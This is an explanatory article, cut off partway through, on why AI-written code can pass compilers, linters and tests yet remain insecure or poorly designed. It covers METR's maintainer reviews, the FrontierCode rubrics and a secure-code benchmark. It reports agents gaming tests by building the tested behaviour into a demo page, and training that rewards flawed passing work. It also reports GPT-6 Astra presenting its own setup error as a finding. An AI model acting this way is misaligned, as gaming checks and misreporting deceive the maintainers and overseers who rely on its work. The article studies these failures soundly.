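# Overseeing AI work whose flaws pass every automated check

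## What automated checks verify and what they leave out

Programmers have long used automated checks, which are programs that accept or reject work without human judgement. A compiler rejects code that breaks the rules of its language, and a test suite runs the code on chosen inputs and compares the results with expected ones. A colleague then reads the code that passes. Programmers rely more on automated checks when an AI system writes the code, because it can produce changes faster than people can read them. Yet code can compile, pass every test and still expose private data, conflict with the project's design or make the next change needlessly hard. Overseeing such work means finding another way to determine whether it is good enough to use. The problem arises wherever a program grades AI work, but researchers have measured it best in software.

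### From a request to a pull request

A coding agent is a language model that reads files, runs commands and edits code over many steps to finish a task. The model only produces text, and an ordinary program called the harness does the rest. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in OpenAI's agent Codex. The harness sends the model the user's request, standing instructions and a list of tools, such as a command line. The model then produces either a final message or a request to use a tool, for example to list the files in a folder. If it requests a tool, the harness runs the command, appends the output to the text so far and sends the whole text back to the model. A single task can take hundreds of these rounds, which end when the model produces a final message. That message may say the work is complete, but it shows only that the agent has stopped.

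An agent can run the project's test suite, read the failures and edit the code until the tests pass, so the checks later used to decide whether the work is acceptable have often already shaped it.

The finished change usually reaches the project as a pull request, a proposal to merge it into the shared code base. According to GitHub's *About pull requests*, each proposal's page shows the changed lines, the discussion, the results of automated checks, and any required reviews or checks that still block merging. A maintainer, a person responsible for the code base, decides whether to merge the change. Reading the check results takes a second, while reading the changed lines may take an hour, so it matters what the results mean.

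### What each check establishes

A compiler translates source code into a form that a machine can run, and it rejects malformed code, such as a call to a function that does not exist. A successful compile shows very little about what the program computes. The static analysis chapter of *Software Engineering at Google* gives an example. A standard Java formula for condensing a 64-bit number also compiles when a programmer applies it to a 32-bit number, but the result then doesn't depend on the number. Google found and fixed 31 cases of this mistake in its own code.

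Linters and static analysers read source code without running it. A linter flags breaches of style and patterns that often signal a mistake, such as an unused variable. Static analysers can also trace how a value travels through a program. Security analysers use this to check whether text entered by an outsider can reach a place where it could do harm. The classic case is SQL injection, in which an attacker types part of a database command into a form and the database executes it. A clean result shows that the tool found none of the patterns it checks for, and those patterns cover some kinds of flaw better than others. OWASP's *Source Code Analysis Tools*, a guide from a software security foundation, lists SQL injection among the flaws that such tools find well and access control (who may see or do what) among those that are difficult to find automatically. Hermann, Peldszus and Berger (2026),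 in *Many Tools, Few Exploitable Vulnerabilities*, reviewed 246 security analysers from the research literature up to 2024 and found that most concentrated on a small set of well-known weaknesses. In their tally of what the tools scan for, injection appears 156 times and access control 82 times.

Tests run the program, so a failing test nearly always points to a real problem. A passing test shows that the program gave the expected result on the input tested. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), which describes a method for building security software with coding agents, ranks a machine-checked proof above tests because the proof covers every possible input, though it shows only that the program meets a written specification.

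All of this assumes that the check ran and could have failed. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) describes an operator who recreated past failures to confirm that her tests caught them. Even so, one audit in her project stopped running without reporting a failure, and a separate report left checks that had produced no result out of its pass rate.

Each of these checks is a proxy, a measurable signal that stands in for people's actual goal. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a paper from the Qwen Team, which builds Alibaba's language models, argues that every possible verifier is a proxy because nobody can measure a person's intent directly. A false pass occurs when a check accepts unacceptable work. Papers on training usually call this a false positive, but people who build static analysers use that term for the opposite error, a warning about sound code.

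### An invented example

Suppose that a company's web shop lets customers log in and look at their invoices. (The company and the code are made up.) A maintainer asks a coding agent for an endpoint, an address on the server to which a customer's browser can send a request, that returns an invoice when given its number. The agent writes this:

```python
@login_required
def get_invoice(number):
    invoice = database.find_invoice(number)
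    if invoice is None:
        return error(404)
    if invoice.country == "Germany":
        tax = invoice.net * 0.19
    elif invoice.country == "France":
        tax = invoice.net * 0.20
    else:  # Spain
        tax = invoice.net * 0.21
    total = f"{invoice.net + tax:.2f} EUR"
    return {"number": number, "total": total}
```

The top line rejects requests from anyone who has not logged in. The function then looks up the invoice and returns a 404 ("not found") code if there is none. Otherwise, it adds the tax for the customer's country and returns the total. The agent also writes two tests. One requests an existing invoice and checks the total, and the other requests an invoice number that does not exist and checks for the 404. Both tests pass, and the linter reports no problems.

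The endpoint still has a security hole. The code checks that the user is logged in but not that the user owns the invoice, so any customer can read anyone's invoice by changing the number. It also has a design flaw. In the second-to-last line, the agent wrote its own code for formatting sums of money instead of using `format_amount`, the shared function that every other page uses. The tax rates are a maintainability problem, meaning that they make the code harder to understand and change safely. They are written inside the function, one in each of three branches, where someone updating the shop's tax rules might not look.

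The security hole closely resembles *CWE-639*, an entry in MITRE's public catalogue of software weaknesses. The entry's example code also fetches an invoice by number. The database query is protected against SQL injection, and the interface offers users only their own invoices, so nobody using it normally would notice anything wrong. But an attacker can bypass the interface and send any invoice number. The weakness is on MITRE's 2025 list of the 25 most dangerous.

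### Four reasons why a check misses a flaw

Sometimes no test includes the input that would reveal the problem. Both tests of the invoice endpoint log in as a customer and request an invoice by number, but neither requests an invoice that belongs to someone else. A test that logs in as customer B, requests customer A's invoice and expects a refusal would fail at once, but somebody has to think of writing it. Coverage, the usual measure of thoroughness, is the share of the code that the tests run, and it doesn't show that this test is missing. *Guidelines on Minimum Standards for Developer Verification of Software* (Black, Guttman and Okun, 2021), written for the US standards institute NIST, recommends at least 80% coverage. Tests with a German, a French, a Spanish and a missing invoice would bring the endpoint to 100% without exposing the fault, because the fault is a line that nobody wrote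 and coverage tools count only lines that exist.

A check also needs something to compare the code with. Black and colleagues say that all verification requires such a reference, which could be a specification, coding standard, security policy or list of common weaknesses. In the example, the maintainer never wrote that an invoice is private to its owner, probably because it seemed too obvious to mention. The security hole therefore has two causes, an untried input and an unwritten rule. The maintainer did not mention `format_amount` either. *The Verification Horizon* notes that the intent behind a real pull request may depend on offline discussions, old project conventions or maintainers' expectations that the written instruction leaves out.

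Unwritten rules also help explain why security analysers do better on injection than on access control. Letting a stranger's text run as a database command is wrong in almost any program, so a toolmaker can write that rule once for everyone, but who may read an invoice depends on the business. Sources differ somewhat on how much this limits the tools. MITRE rates static analysis as highly effective against this access-control weakness, though it claims only that the method finds "some instances", while OWASP lists access control among the method's weak points. A plausible explanation is that the tools do well where a project marks its permission checks in a standard way and poorly elsewhere. More tests help here only once someone has stated the rule, but checking it can then take little work. For example, Google's developers can declare that two passages in different files must change together,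 and an analyser then warns when a change touches only one.

The tax rates show a different difficulty, a flaw that matters only when the code has to change. If the company starts selling in Italy, where the rate is 22%, an Italian invoice will fall through to the last branch and get the Spanish rate, with no error message. More tests of what the shop does now can't expose this, because every total is correct today. *Needle in the Repo* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses small code bases built to reveal such flaws. In one task, agents had to extend an addition function to further types of number over three steps. In 17 of 23 combinations of model and setup, the agent wrote a separate copy of the function for each type, where a single general version would have handled them all. The copies passed every functional test but failed a second check, which inspected how the code was built. This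 combination of results occurred in 64 of the study's 483 outcomes. Any such verdict rests partly on the researchers' view of good design, and a programmer could reasonably defend a few one-line copies.

The remaining flaws lie in how a piece of code relates to the rest of the system. The agent's line for writing out the total produces the same text as `format_amount`, so no test that compares outputs can tell them apart. The line is a flaw only because that helper exists elsewhere, so a careful reader who saw only the function would not notice a problem either. Many static tools are limited in the same way. Almost all the analysers in the system that Google describes examined one function at a time. The remedy is a tool that searches the whole code base for duplicates, or a reviewer who knows the project.

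### What a pass is worth

Suppose an agent submits 100 changes, 70 of them pass every automated check, and a careful reviewer would accept 35 of those 70. The pass rate is 70%, but the chance that a passing change is acceptable is only 50%. A maintainer who merges everything that passes will merge 35 changes that the reviewer would reject.

The maintainer needs to know what share of passing changes are acceptable, because the decision is always about a change that has already passed. The pass rate doesn't measure this, and it can be higher for the worse agent. If another agent gets only 50 of 100 changes through the check, and 45 of those are acceptable, it has a lower pass rate than the first agent but delivers more usable work, and 90% of its passing changes are acceptable.

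The share of passing work that is acceptable depends on the agent as well as on the check. Let *a* be the fraction of all submissions that are acceptable, *s* the chance that acceptable work passes and *f* the chance that unacceptable work passes. Then:

share of passing work that is acceptable = *a·s* / (*a·s* + (1 − *a*)·*f*)

If the 30 rejected changes in the example were all unacceptable, then *a* is 0.35, *s* is 1 and *f* is 35/65, or about 0.54. Work that passes the check has a 50% chance of being acceptable, up from 35% before the check. With the same check, 81% of passing work would be acceptable for an agent whose work is acceptable 70% of the time, and 17% for an agent that succeeds 10% of the time. These figures hold *f* fixed, but in practice it may change too, since different agents make different mistakes. The share of unacceptable work that passes (54%) is easy to confuse with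 the share of passing work that is unacceptable (50%).

An automated check can't measure what share of the work it passes is acceptable. Someone has to judge a sample of passing work by a separate standard, as several studies have done with experienced maintainers. Small samples give imprecise estimates. A reviewer who accepts 25 of 50 randomly chosen passes can place the true share only between roughly 36% and 64%.

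### When the check becomes the target

Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. People then try to raise the measure in whatever way is easiest, even if that does nothing for the goal behind it.

In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) asked GitHub's Copilot agent, running on either Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5, to rebuild a table component for web pages as a library that other programmers could reuse. They scored the result with 222 tests, which operated a demonstration page in a browser. In six runs without access to the tests, the agent produced real but unfinished libraries that passed between 148 and 189 of them. In the other twelve runs, the agent could run the tests but not read their code. One of those runs never used them and scored 161. The other eleven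 scored 221 or 222, but in seven of them the agent had built some of the tested behaviour straight into the demonstration page and left the corresponding part of the library unused or missing. To confirm this, the researchers replaced the library's code for resizing columns with code that did nothing, and in one such run all 29 resizing tests still passed. The study is small, covering 18 runs of one task. Its tests were accurate in the sense that a correct library would have passed them all, but they did not measure whether anyone could reuse the result.

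Training puts the same kind of pressure on the model itself. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt with a number called the reward, and training makes the steps in high-scoring attempts more likely. For coding tasks, the reward is often just a pass or a fail. *The Verification Horizon* describes how the Qwen Team builds such tasks from pull requests that maintainers have already merged. The team restores the code to its state before the repair, keeps the tests that came with the repair, and has the agent attempt its own. A script then runs the tests and converts the result into a reward. The team accepts a script only if it fails the faulty code and passes the maintainers' repair. This shows that the tests can detect the original fault, but not that they cover everything the maintainers wanted. Flawed work that passes the tests therefore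 gets the same reward as sound work, and training reinforces the steps that produced it. Training also discourages sound solutions that the tests wrongly reject.

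## How experts judge work that has passed the tests

METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, has run two studies of how often AI agents' code is fit to merge when it passes the tests. Its staff reviewed 15 changes in the first study, and maintainers reviewed nearly 300 in the second.

### A first review of 18 tasks

METR's *Research Update*, published in August 2025, used 18 issues (requests for a fix or a new feature) from two open-source projects. Fifteen came from stdlib-js, a JavaScript library with about 8 million lines of code, and three from hypothesis, a Python testing tool with about 100,000 lines. The projects' maintainers had already solved these issues, taking 1.3 hours on average. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted each one without seeing the tests that came with the human solution. METR ran those tests on the agent's code, and its staff separately judged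 whether the change was fit to merge as it stood.

The agent's code passed the tests 38% of the time, give or take 19 percentage points. The staff reviewed one attempt at each of 15 tasks, excluding runs in which the agent had found the human solution online, and judged none of the attempts ready to merge. Four of the 15 had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three lacked proper documentation, three broke formatting or typing rules, and two had other quality problems, such as brittle or hard-to-read code. One did not implement the core function correctly.

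METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make a change that passed the tests ready to merge, about a third of the time the original work took. It calls these estimates very rough. The tasks came from an earlier METR trial in which experienced open-source developers worked more slowly with AI tools, and such repairs may help explain why.

Only four of the changes passed the tests. If reviewers would accept half of such work, they would still reject all four about one time in 16. The two projects are also large and mature, with stricter rules on documentation and testing than many companies apply to their own code. Automated tools could have caught some of the defects, since a linter can find formatting errors. The study compared a full review with tests alone, so it overstates what would get past a project's complete set of checks. Its most useful finding may be that,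 in this small sample, defects other than faulty core function, such as poor documentation, formatting or readability, were about as common in changes that passed the tests as in changes that failed them.

### Blind review by the projects' maintainers

For the second study, published in March 2026, METR used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from 12 open-source projects. OpenAI released the benchmark in 2024, and it was long a standard one for coding agents. OpenAI retired it in February 2026 (Ganhotra, 2026, *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*). An agent gets credit for an issue if its code passes the benchmark's tests.

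METR recruited four active maintainers: two from scikit-learn (a machine-learning library), one from Sphinx (a documentation generator) and one from pytest (a testing tool). These three projects account for 95 of the 500 issues. The maintainers reviewed 296 changes by five models, the oldest a mid-2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newest Claude Sonnet 4.5. Of these, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests and 31 had failed. METR mixed in 47 of the original human solutions and did not tell the maintainers who had written each change.

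The maintainers reviewed the changes on GitHub, in a private copy of the project as it stood when the issue was open. They either accepted a change or requested more work, gave their main reason, and estimated how close the change was to being ready to merge. METR made some allowances for the agents by removing stray debugging files and asking the maintainers to overlook missing tests, the only defect that all four passing changes in the first study had shared.

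After a correction for the maintainers' strictness, the share of attempts that passed the tests was on average 24.2 percentage points higher than the share the maintainers would merge (standard error 2.7 points). Without the correction, the gap was 34.9 points. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the changes that pass.

To calculate these rates, METR assumed that the maintainers would reject every change that failed the tests. It checked this assumption using the 31 failing changes, which covered 27 issues. The tests had rejected a valid solution on only one of those issues, so correcting for such errors barely altered the results.

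METR sorted the rejections into three main groups. Some changes contained bugs or did not fix the reported problem, so the tests had missed a functional failure. Others fixed the problem but broke something else in the project. The rest worked but fell short on code quality, for example because they were wordy or ignored the project's conventions.

The mix of failures changed from model to model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers also found more passing changes that did not solve the problem. The acceptance rate hardly rose with Claude Opus 4, as many attempts that would once have failed the tests now passed them but fell short on quality alone. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Opus 4 mostly in quality. GPT-5, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.5 had almost the same test results, passing on 61, 60 and 63 of the 95 issues respectively, but GPT-5's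 code quality was substantially worse than that of the Anthropic models.

### The human baseline

The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human solutions, even though the projects had in fact merged all of them. If reviewers send back a third of the work that once met the projects' own standard, an agent whose work was just as good could not expect to do better than 68% either. METR therefore divides each acceptance rate by this baseline:

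adjusted acceptance rate = raw acceptance rate / 0.68

A model with a raw rate of 34% thus gets an adjusted rate of 50%, which means maintainers accept its work half as often as they accept merged human work. The test results don't need this correction, because all the human solutions pass the tests.

The raw and adjusted gaps imply the average pass and acceptance rates. Let *t* be the percentage of attempts that pass the tests and *m* the percentage that maintainers accept. Then *t* − *m* = 34.9 and *t* − *m*/0.68 = 24.2, so *t* is about 58 and *m* is about 23, or 33 after adjustment. Maintainers therefore accepted roughly 39% of the changes that passed the tests, or 58% after adjustment.

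Dividing by the baseline is fair only if maintainers are equally strict with sound changes from people and from agents, and never accept an unsound one. If they accepted 10% of unsound changes, a raw rate of 34% would mean that 41% of the agent's work was sound, rather than 50%. The baseline is also uncertain because it rests on only 47 solutions, which are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 54% to 80%. Over that range, the same 34% would become anything from 63% down to 43%, and the average gap would run from about 15 to 29 points. METR's error margins don't include this uncertainty. The evidence that a gap exists is therefore much stronger than the evidence for its size.

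Maintainers rejected some code that their own projects had merged, partly because reviewers can request changes even when a solution is nearly finished. On average, the maintainers rated the human solutions as 90% of the way to being fit to merge, and they rated 85% of them at 80% or more. Two reviewers can agree that a change is nearly finished and still disagree about whether to ask for another round. METR repeated its analysis with a looser standard, accepting any change that the maintainer rated more than 80% of the way there. A raw gap of 23.8 points remained, so fussiness over final details can't explain the whole difference.

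The conditions of the study may have added to the noise. Projects normally use continuous integration, a service that runs the tests and linters on every proposed change and shows reviewers the results. METR could not run it on old versions of the code, so the maintainers had to rely on METR's statement that a change had passed. Some maintainers may also have recognised a human solution from years before, which would raise the baseline. The two scikit-learn maintainers divided their project's changes between them, so the study did not directly measure how often two experts agree about the same piece of work.

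One maintainer's verdict is therefore weak evidence about one change. An agent's acceptance rate over hundreds of changes, compared with the rate for human work under the same review, is much better evidence about the agent. That rate still depends on today's human standards, which METR expects may shift as agents write and review more code. In its earlier study, METR thought it somewhat unlikely that tidy code and documentation would matter less to AI systems, even though they have better short-term memory and more memorised knowledge than people. Its reason was that tidy code and documentation are useful in any project that grows large.

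### Writing the judgement down

Maintainers have little time, and a new agent would need a new round of reviews. An expert can write a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for scoring work, once and apply it to any number of attempts. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark built this way by Cognition, which sells a coding agent called Devin. More than 20 maintainers wrote 150 tasks from 36 open-source projects, spending over 40 hours on each task. They also defined what a change would need before they would merge it.

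Ordinary programs check many of the criteria. They run hidden tests, build the project, apply its linter, and measure whether the agent changed files or added lines beyond what the task needed. One check runs the agent's own tests on the unrepaired code, where they should fail. If they pass there, they can't detect the fault the agent was supposed to fix. A judge model (a language model used to score work) assesses qualities such as readability and fit with the project's conventions, comparing the change with a written criterion for each. Another language model adapts the hidden tests where necessary, so that a sound solution doesn't fail just because the agent chose a different function name.

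The maintainer gives each criterion a weight and decides whether it is a blocker, a requirement so important that failing it would stop the merge. If *wᵢ* is the weight of criterion *i*, and *pᵢ* is 1 when the change meets it and 0 otherwise, the scoring works like this:

score = 0 if the change fails any blocker; otherwise score = Σ *wᵢpᵢ* / Σ *wᵢ*

The hypothetical invoice endpoint, which let any customer read anyone's invoice, shows the effect. Suppose its maintainer writes four criteria with weights that add up to 10.

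| Criterion | Blocker | Weight | Original code | Ownership check added | `format_amount` used as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returns the correct total | Yes | 4 | Met | Met | Met |
| Refuses other customers' invoices | Yes | 3 | Not met | Met | Met |
| Uses `format_amount` | No | 2 | Not met | Not met | Met |
| Keeps tax rates in one shared place | No | 1 | Not met | Not met | Not met |
| **Score** | | | **0%** | **70%** | **90%** |

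A plain weighted average would give the original code 40%, as if a correct total partly made up for exposing private data. The blocker rule removes that credit. Once the code passes both blockers, the remaining criteria distinguish an acceptable change from a better one.

FrontierCode runs each model five times per task and reports both the average score and the pass rate, which is the share of attempts that clear every blocker. If five attempts at the invoice task score 0%, 0%, 70%, 70% and 90%, the average score is 46% but the pass rate is 60%. Under the rubric, the pass rate is the share of work that a maintainer would merge. The average score can be lower than that share but never higher, because a failed attempt scores 0% and a passing one scores at most 100%.

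A written standard can have loopholes, so each task's author tries to earn a passing score with bad work, as a lazy or dishonest programmer might. The author also writes a valid solution unlike the expected one, to see whether the rubric wrongly rejects it. Four more solutions of varying quality test whether the scores differ as they should. Devin searches for further loopholes, and a Cognition researcher reviews every task. Cognition reports that this process produced 81% fewer errors than earlier benchmarks, but its announcement applies that figure to false passes in one place and to all grading errors in another.

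One task shows how fine the maintainers' distinctions can be. The agent had to create a function called `LOG_WARNING` and use it for every warning that a program prints. When a warning ran over several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 consistently sent the first line through the function and the rest directly to the error stream, where the function currently sends its text. The output is the same as if every line had gone through the function, so a test of the output would pass either way. But if someone later makes `LOG_WARNING` write to a file, only the first line of each warning will go there. The maintainer made this criterion a blocker, and the solution scored zero.

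Another maintainer might have called it a minor flaw, and then the same code could have earned most of the marks. A rubric fixes one expert's answer in advance and applies it to every attempt. This removes much of the variation that METR found between verdicts, but it doesn't settle the disagreement between experts, and any bias in the original choice remains. The judge model also adds errors. But other people can read the rubric and dispute each criterion, and a developer can also use it as a reward in training.

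### Three versions of FrontierCode

Version 1.0 appeared in June 2026. Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest scores, with 51.8% on the full set of 150 tasks (Extended), 34.3% on the hardest 100 (Main), and 13.4% on the hardest 50 (Diamond). GPT-5.5 scored 6.3% on Diamond.

Version 1.1 of FrontierCode dealt with agents that look up answers. It permits legitimate use of the internet but gives zero to any run flagged for consulting a source that contains the solution, according to *FrontierCode 1.1*, a description by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress.

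Version 2.0 followed on 27 October 2026. According to Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), it has 43% more blocking criteria than its predecessor, draws on 55% more projects, and needs changes that are 89% longer on average. The new criteria put more weight on thoroughness. If the request describes a bug in one part of the code and the same bug exists in a parallel part, for instance, the agent should find and fix both. These are the scores that Cognition published at the launch, with version 1.1 represented by its Main set:

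| Model | Version 2.0 | Version 1.1 | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 24.3% | 47.0% | 22.7 |
| SWE-2 | 23.9% | 50.0% | 26.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 19.3% | 43.9% | 24.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% | 26.5 |

The two leaders lost about 10 points each, while most others lost 20 or more. Scores were closer together on version 1.1 than on the larger tasks with stricter criteria. Cognition changed the tasks and the criteria together, so the scores can't show which change mattered more.

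Cognition has an interest in the outcome because it sells Devin and trains SWE-2. Its *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) advertised the model in September with its FrontierCode 1.1 score, which was within a point of Claude Fable 5.1's at a much lower cost. On the new version, SWE-2 fell from third place to sixth among the eight models in the table. Kimi K3, the model from which Cognition developed SWE-2, lost almost as many points, so the drop probably doesn't come from anything peculiar to Cognition's training.

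Outsiders can't easily check the rubrics, because Cognition said in June that it did not plan to release the tasks, fearing they would end up in training data. The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, which publishes *AI Coding Agent Benchmarks & Leaderboard*, runs its own implementation of version 2.0, with 132 tasks and three attempts at each. This guards against errors in how Cognition runs the models, but Cognition and its maintainers still supply the criteria.

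Building the benchmark also revealed flaws in human work. In 80% of the version 2.0 tasks, Cognition's reference solution differs from the change the project merged, often because an audit found a subtle case that the merged change mishandled. In one project, an auditing agent found a security vulnerability in the merged code. METR's maintainers rejected a third of merged human solutions, and some of those rejections may therefore have been correct.

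### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Outside software there is often no test suite, so evaluation relies entirely on expert judgement. Epoch AI gave leading models tasks that its own staff do regularly, such as planning research projects and designing charts, and scored the results against the standard it applies to employees. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best in October, each meeting 65% of the criteria on average. In November, Epoch AI tested six models, including the newer Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the employee standard, although those two models led Epoch AI's own index of benchmark results.

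Hong and colleagues count a score of 65% as a failure. Epoch AI would have rejected or revised every one of those pieces of work if an employee had submitted it, and someone still has to find and correct the mistakes. The models may also have met mostly the easier criteria, since they did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that called for judgement.

GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set the limit on their output length too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about the models' abilities rather than a fault in its own setup. Because the experiment still ran to the end, a check for completion would have passed, much as a software test can pass despite a bug.

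These tasks come from one organisation, which judges them by its own standards, so the scores are weak evidence about office work in general. But Epoch AI has a practical reason to grade accurately, because it delegates tasks to models that can do them. It has already removed a basic charting task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. Removing tasks once models master them will also make the average score understate progress.

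### How fast the gap is closing

The share of passing work that experts find acceptable can rise even if the gap between the pass rate and the acceptance rate doesn't narrow. Suppose an agent's pass rate rises from 60% to 80% while its acceptance rate rises from 35% to 55%. The gap is 25 points both times, but the share of passing work that is acceptable rises from 58% to 69%.

There is strong evidence that more AI work now meets expert standards. On the Main set of FrontierCode, the best score rose from 34.3% in June 2026 to 54.6% in October, although the change of version makes the comparison inexact. Scores rose similarly on the Remote Labor Index, which covers freelance projects such as architecture, animation and graphic design. Human evaluators compare each AI product with one that a paid professional made for the same project. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital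 Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 did at least as well as the professional on 15.8% of projects, compared with 2.5% for the best agent at the index's launch. The newer models also had better tools and instructions, so the improvement isn't entirely due to the models themselves.

Evidence on whether the gap is changing is much weaker. In METR's second study, test results improved 9.6 points a year faster than adjusted acceptance rates, which would mean the gap was widening, but the standard error was 5.5 points. When METR kept only the models that had led the field at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, and among the scikit-learn changes, acceptance rates improved faster than test results. METR itself calls this weak evidence. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is more than a year old, so the 24-point gap may not describe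 current agents.

### Whether better prompting would close it

METR thinks better instructions could probably resolve many of the remaining quality problems, and it explicitly does not treat its results as a limit on what the models can do. The agents in its studies had one attempt and no reviewer's comments, whereas human contributors usually revise their work after feedback. Many of the defects in the first study also look easy to fix. An agent that has left out the documentation may need only a reminder, and METR suggested that project-specific instructions with good examples might narrow the gap.

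Later results suggest that instructions alone would probably not be enough. FrontierCode gives agents the project's written guidelines on testing, formatting and style, yet the best model scored only 45.5% when version 2.0 launched. In the `LOG_WARNING` task, Opus 4.8 was told to use the new function for every warning but bypassed it after the first line. Epoch AI supplied many examples of its house style for a chart, and Fable 5.1 still produced a cluttered graph. None of these tests compared the same agent with and without better instructions, so they don't show how much the guidance helped.

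More detailed instructions also move work back to the person who writes them. Cognition contrasts its own short requests with a task from another benchmark, Terminal-Bench 4.0. The task asks for a faster version of part of a software library, lists the features that the agent may leave out, explains how the hidden checks work and states the required speed. Few people write requests like that in ordinary work, and no one can include a rule they haven't thought of. The maintainer of the invoice shop could have written "customers may see only their own invoices", but someone who had thought of that rule could also have written the missing test.

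Feedback after the first attempt might help more, because a reviewer can respond to the flaws in that attempt. It also takes the reviewer's time, which an acceptance rate for first attempts does not measure. METR proposes a study that would include that time by comparing how long agents and people take to reach a finished change when both can revise their work after review.

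## Security flaws that ordinary use does not reveal

Many security flaws, like the one in the hypothetical invoice endpoint, consist of behaviour that nobody requested. The program does its job, but it also allows something harmful that only an attacker would try. Functional tests pass because they check requested behaviour. A security test instead attacks the running program and checks whether the attack succeeds.

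### Testing for what must not happen

Log injection, in which an outsider's text creates false entries in a program's log, is a simple example. *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (2026) describes a functional test that sends "Hello, World!" to a logging function and checks the format of the logged line. A security test could send text containing a line break followed by a fake log entry, then check that the log gains only one entry. Code that copies its input straight into the log would pass the functional test but fail the security test.

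A security flaw can remain even when a written rule covers it. Networks split long messages into fragments, and an attacker can send fragments that overlap, so that one overwrites part of another. In an experiment in *When Talk Isn't Code* (2026), the model Kimi 2.6 wrote three programs to reassemble fragments, and the protocol notes included a rule about overlaps. All three programs passed every public test, but 22 of the 25 attacks with a clear outcome succeeded because the code joined the fragments without checking for overlaps. In another version of the experiment, the same model's programs did check for overlaps, and only 2 of 27 attacks succeeded.

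Repairing code until it passes functional tests may even make it less secure. When another model, MiniMax-2.5, wrote programs to handle web requests, 25% of attacks on the programs succeeded if the model had no tests, and 42% succeeded if it could use functional tests to repair its code. The rate was again 25% in a third version of the experiment, so the increase may be partly due to chance.

Security tests are also misleading on their own, because a program that does nothing resists every attack. Researchers therefore report a joint rate, the share of tasks where the same code passes both functional and security tests.

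### The Last Secure Code Benchmark

*Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents by giving them requests that never mentioned security and then attacking the code they produced. The benchmark, published in October, covers 150 real vulnerabilities in seven programming languages. Of these, 115 come from public records, and security experts recreated the other 35 from flaws in their companies' Java code.

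The researchers turned each vulnerability into three tasks, making 450 in all. One task removed the functions that contained the flaw, another removed the whole files, and the third removed a larger part of the project. The median task of each kind required 94, 480 and 2,480 lines of code. An agent received a description of what the missing code should do and could build and run the project, but it had no internet access and never saw the functional or security test suites.

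Many of the security tests that came with the public vulnerabilities checked the code's text rather than its behaviour. Flawed code could pass one of them with a single added comment. The experts therefore had both the functional and security suites rewritten so that every security test attacks the running program. The flawed original had to pass the functional suite and fail the security suite, while the repaired version had to pass both. The researchers also pasted the lines of the repair into the flawed code as comments, which changes the text but not the behaviour, and dropped any task whose security suite accepted the result. They also dropped tasks where an agent could pass either suite without writing anything.

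Each model attempted every task once:

| Model | Passes functional tests | Passes both suites | Secure share of working code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 91.1% | 25.1% | 27.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.1% | 24.7% | 27.7% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.3% | 22.0% | 24.6% |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.1% | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73.6% | 18.0% | 24.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 91.3% | 16.4% | 18.0% |

Someone who accepted all of Fable 5's working solutions would have merged 410 changes, 297 of them with a vulnerability that the security tests could exploit. The functional results are also a poor guide to which model writes the most secure code. Kimi K3 had the highest functional pass rate but the lowest rate of passing both the functional and security tests. DeepSeek-V4-Pro completed far fewer tasks than the other models, but its working code was secure about as often as that of Qwen3.8-Max or GLM-5.3.

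Larger tasks did not make security worse. GPT-5.6 Sol's joint rate rose from 20.0% when it filled in functions to 30.7% when it rebuilt a larger part of the project. Wu and colleagues suggest that the code around a small gap leads an agent to reproduce the flawed original, while an agent that designs a whole module chooses its own checks. Memory may also play a role, since experts who examined 20 failures per model found that Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol often reproduced a public project's code from memory, including the vulnerability. Fable 5 was also inconsistent, avoiding the same vulnerability at all three task sizes in only 12% of cases.

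Alibaba's Qwen Team helped build the benchmark, and its model Qwen3.8-Max drafted the tests and task descriptions. That could have given Qwen3.8-Max an advantage, but it ranked in the middle of the models tested. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models, so the scores are for agents from around mid-2026.

### An importer that passed all 14 functional tests

Careful work can still leave a serious security hole, as in one task involving YAML, a plain-text format that programs use for settings. A tag in a YAML file can tell the program to create a particular kind of object, and creating some objects has side effects, such as writing a file. Turning stored text back into objects, called deserialization, is dangerous when an attacker can supply the text.

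The project, a platform for managing settings, can export them as an archive of YAML files and import such archives. The agents had to rewrite the file that does this. The description required the code to parse each entry "as YAML into a mapping" (a set of names and values) but did not specify how.

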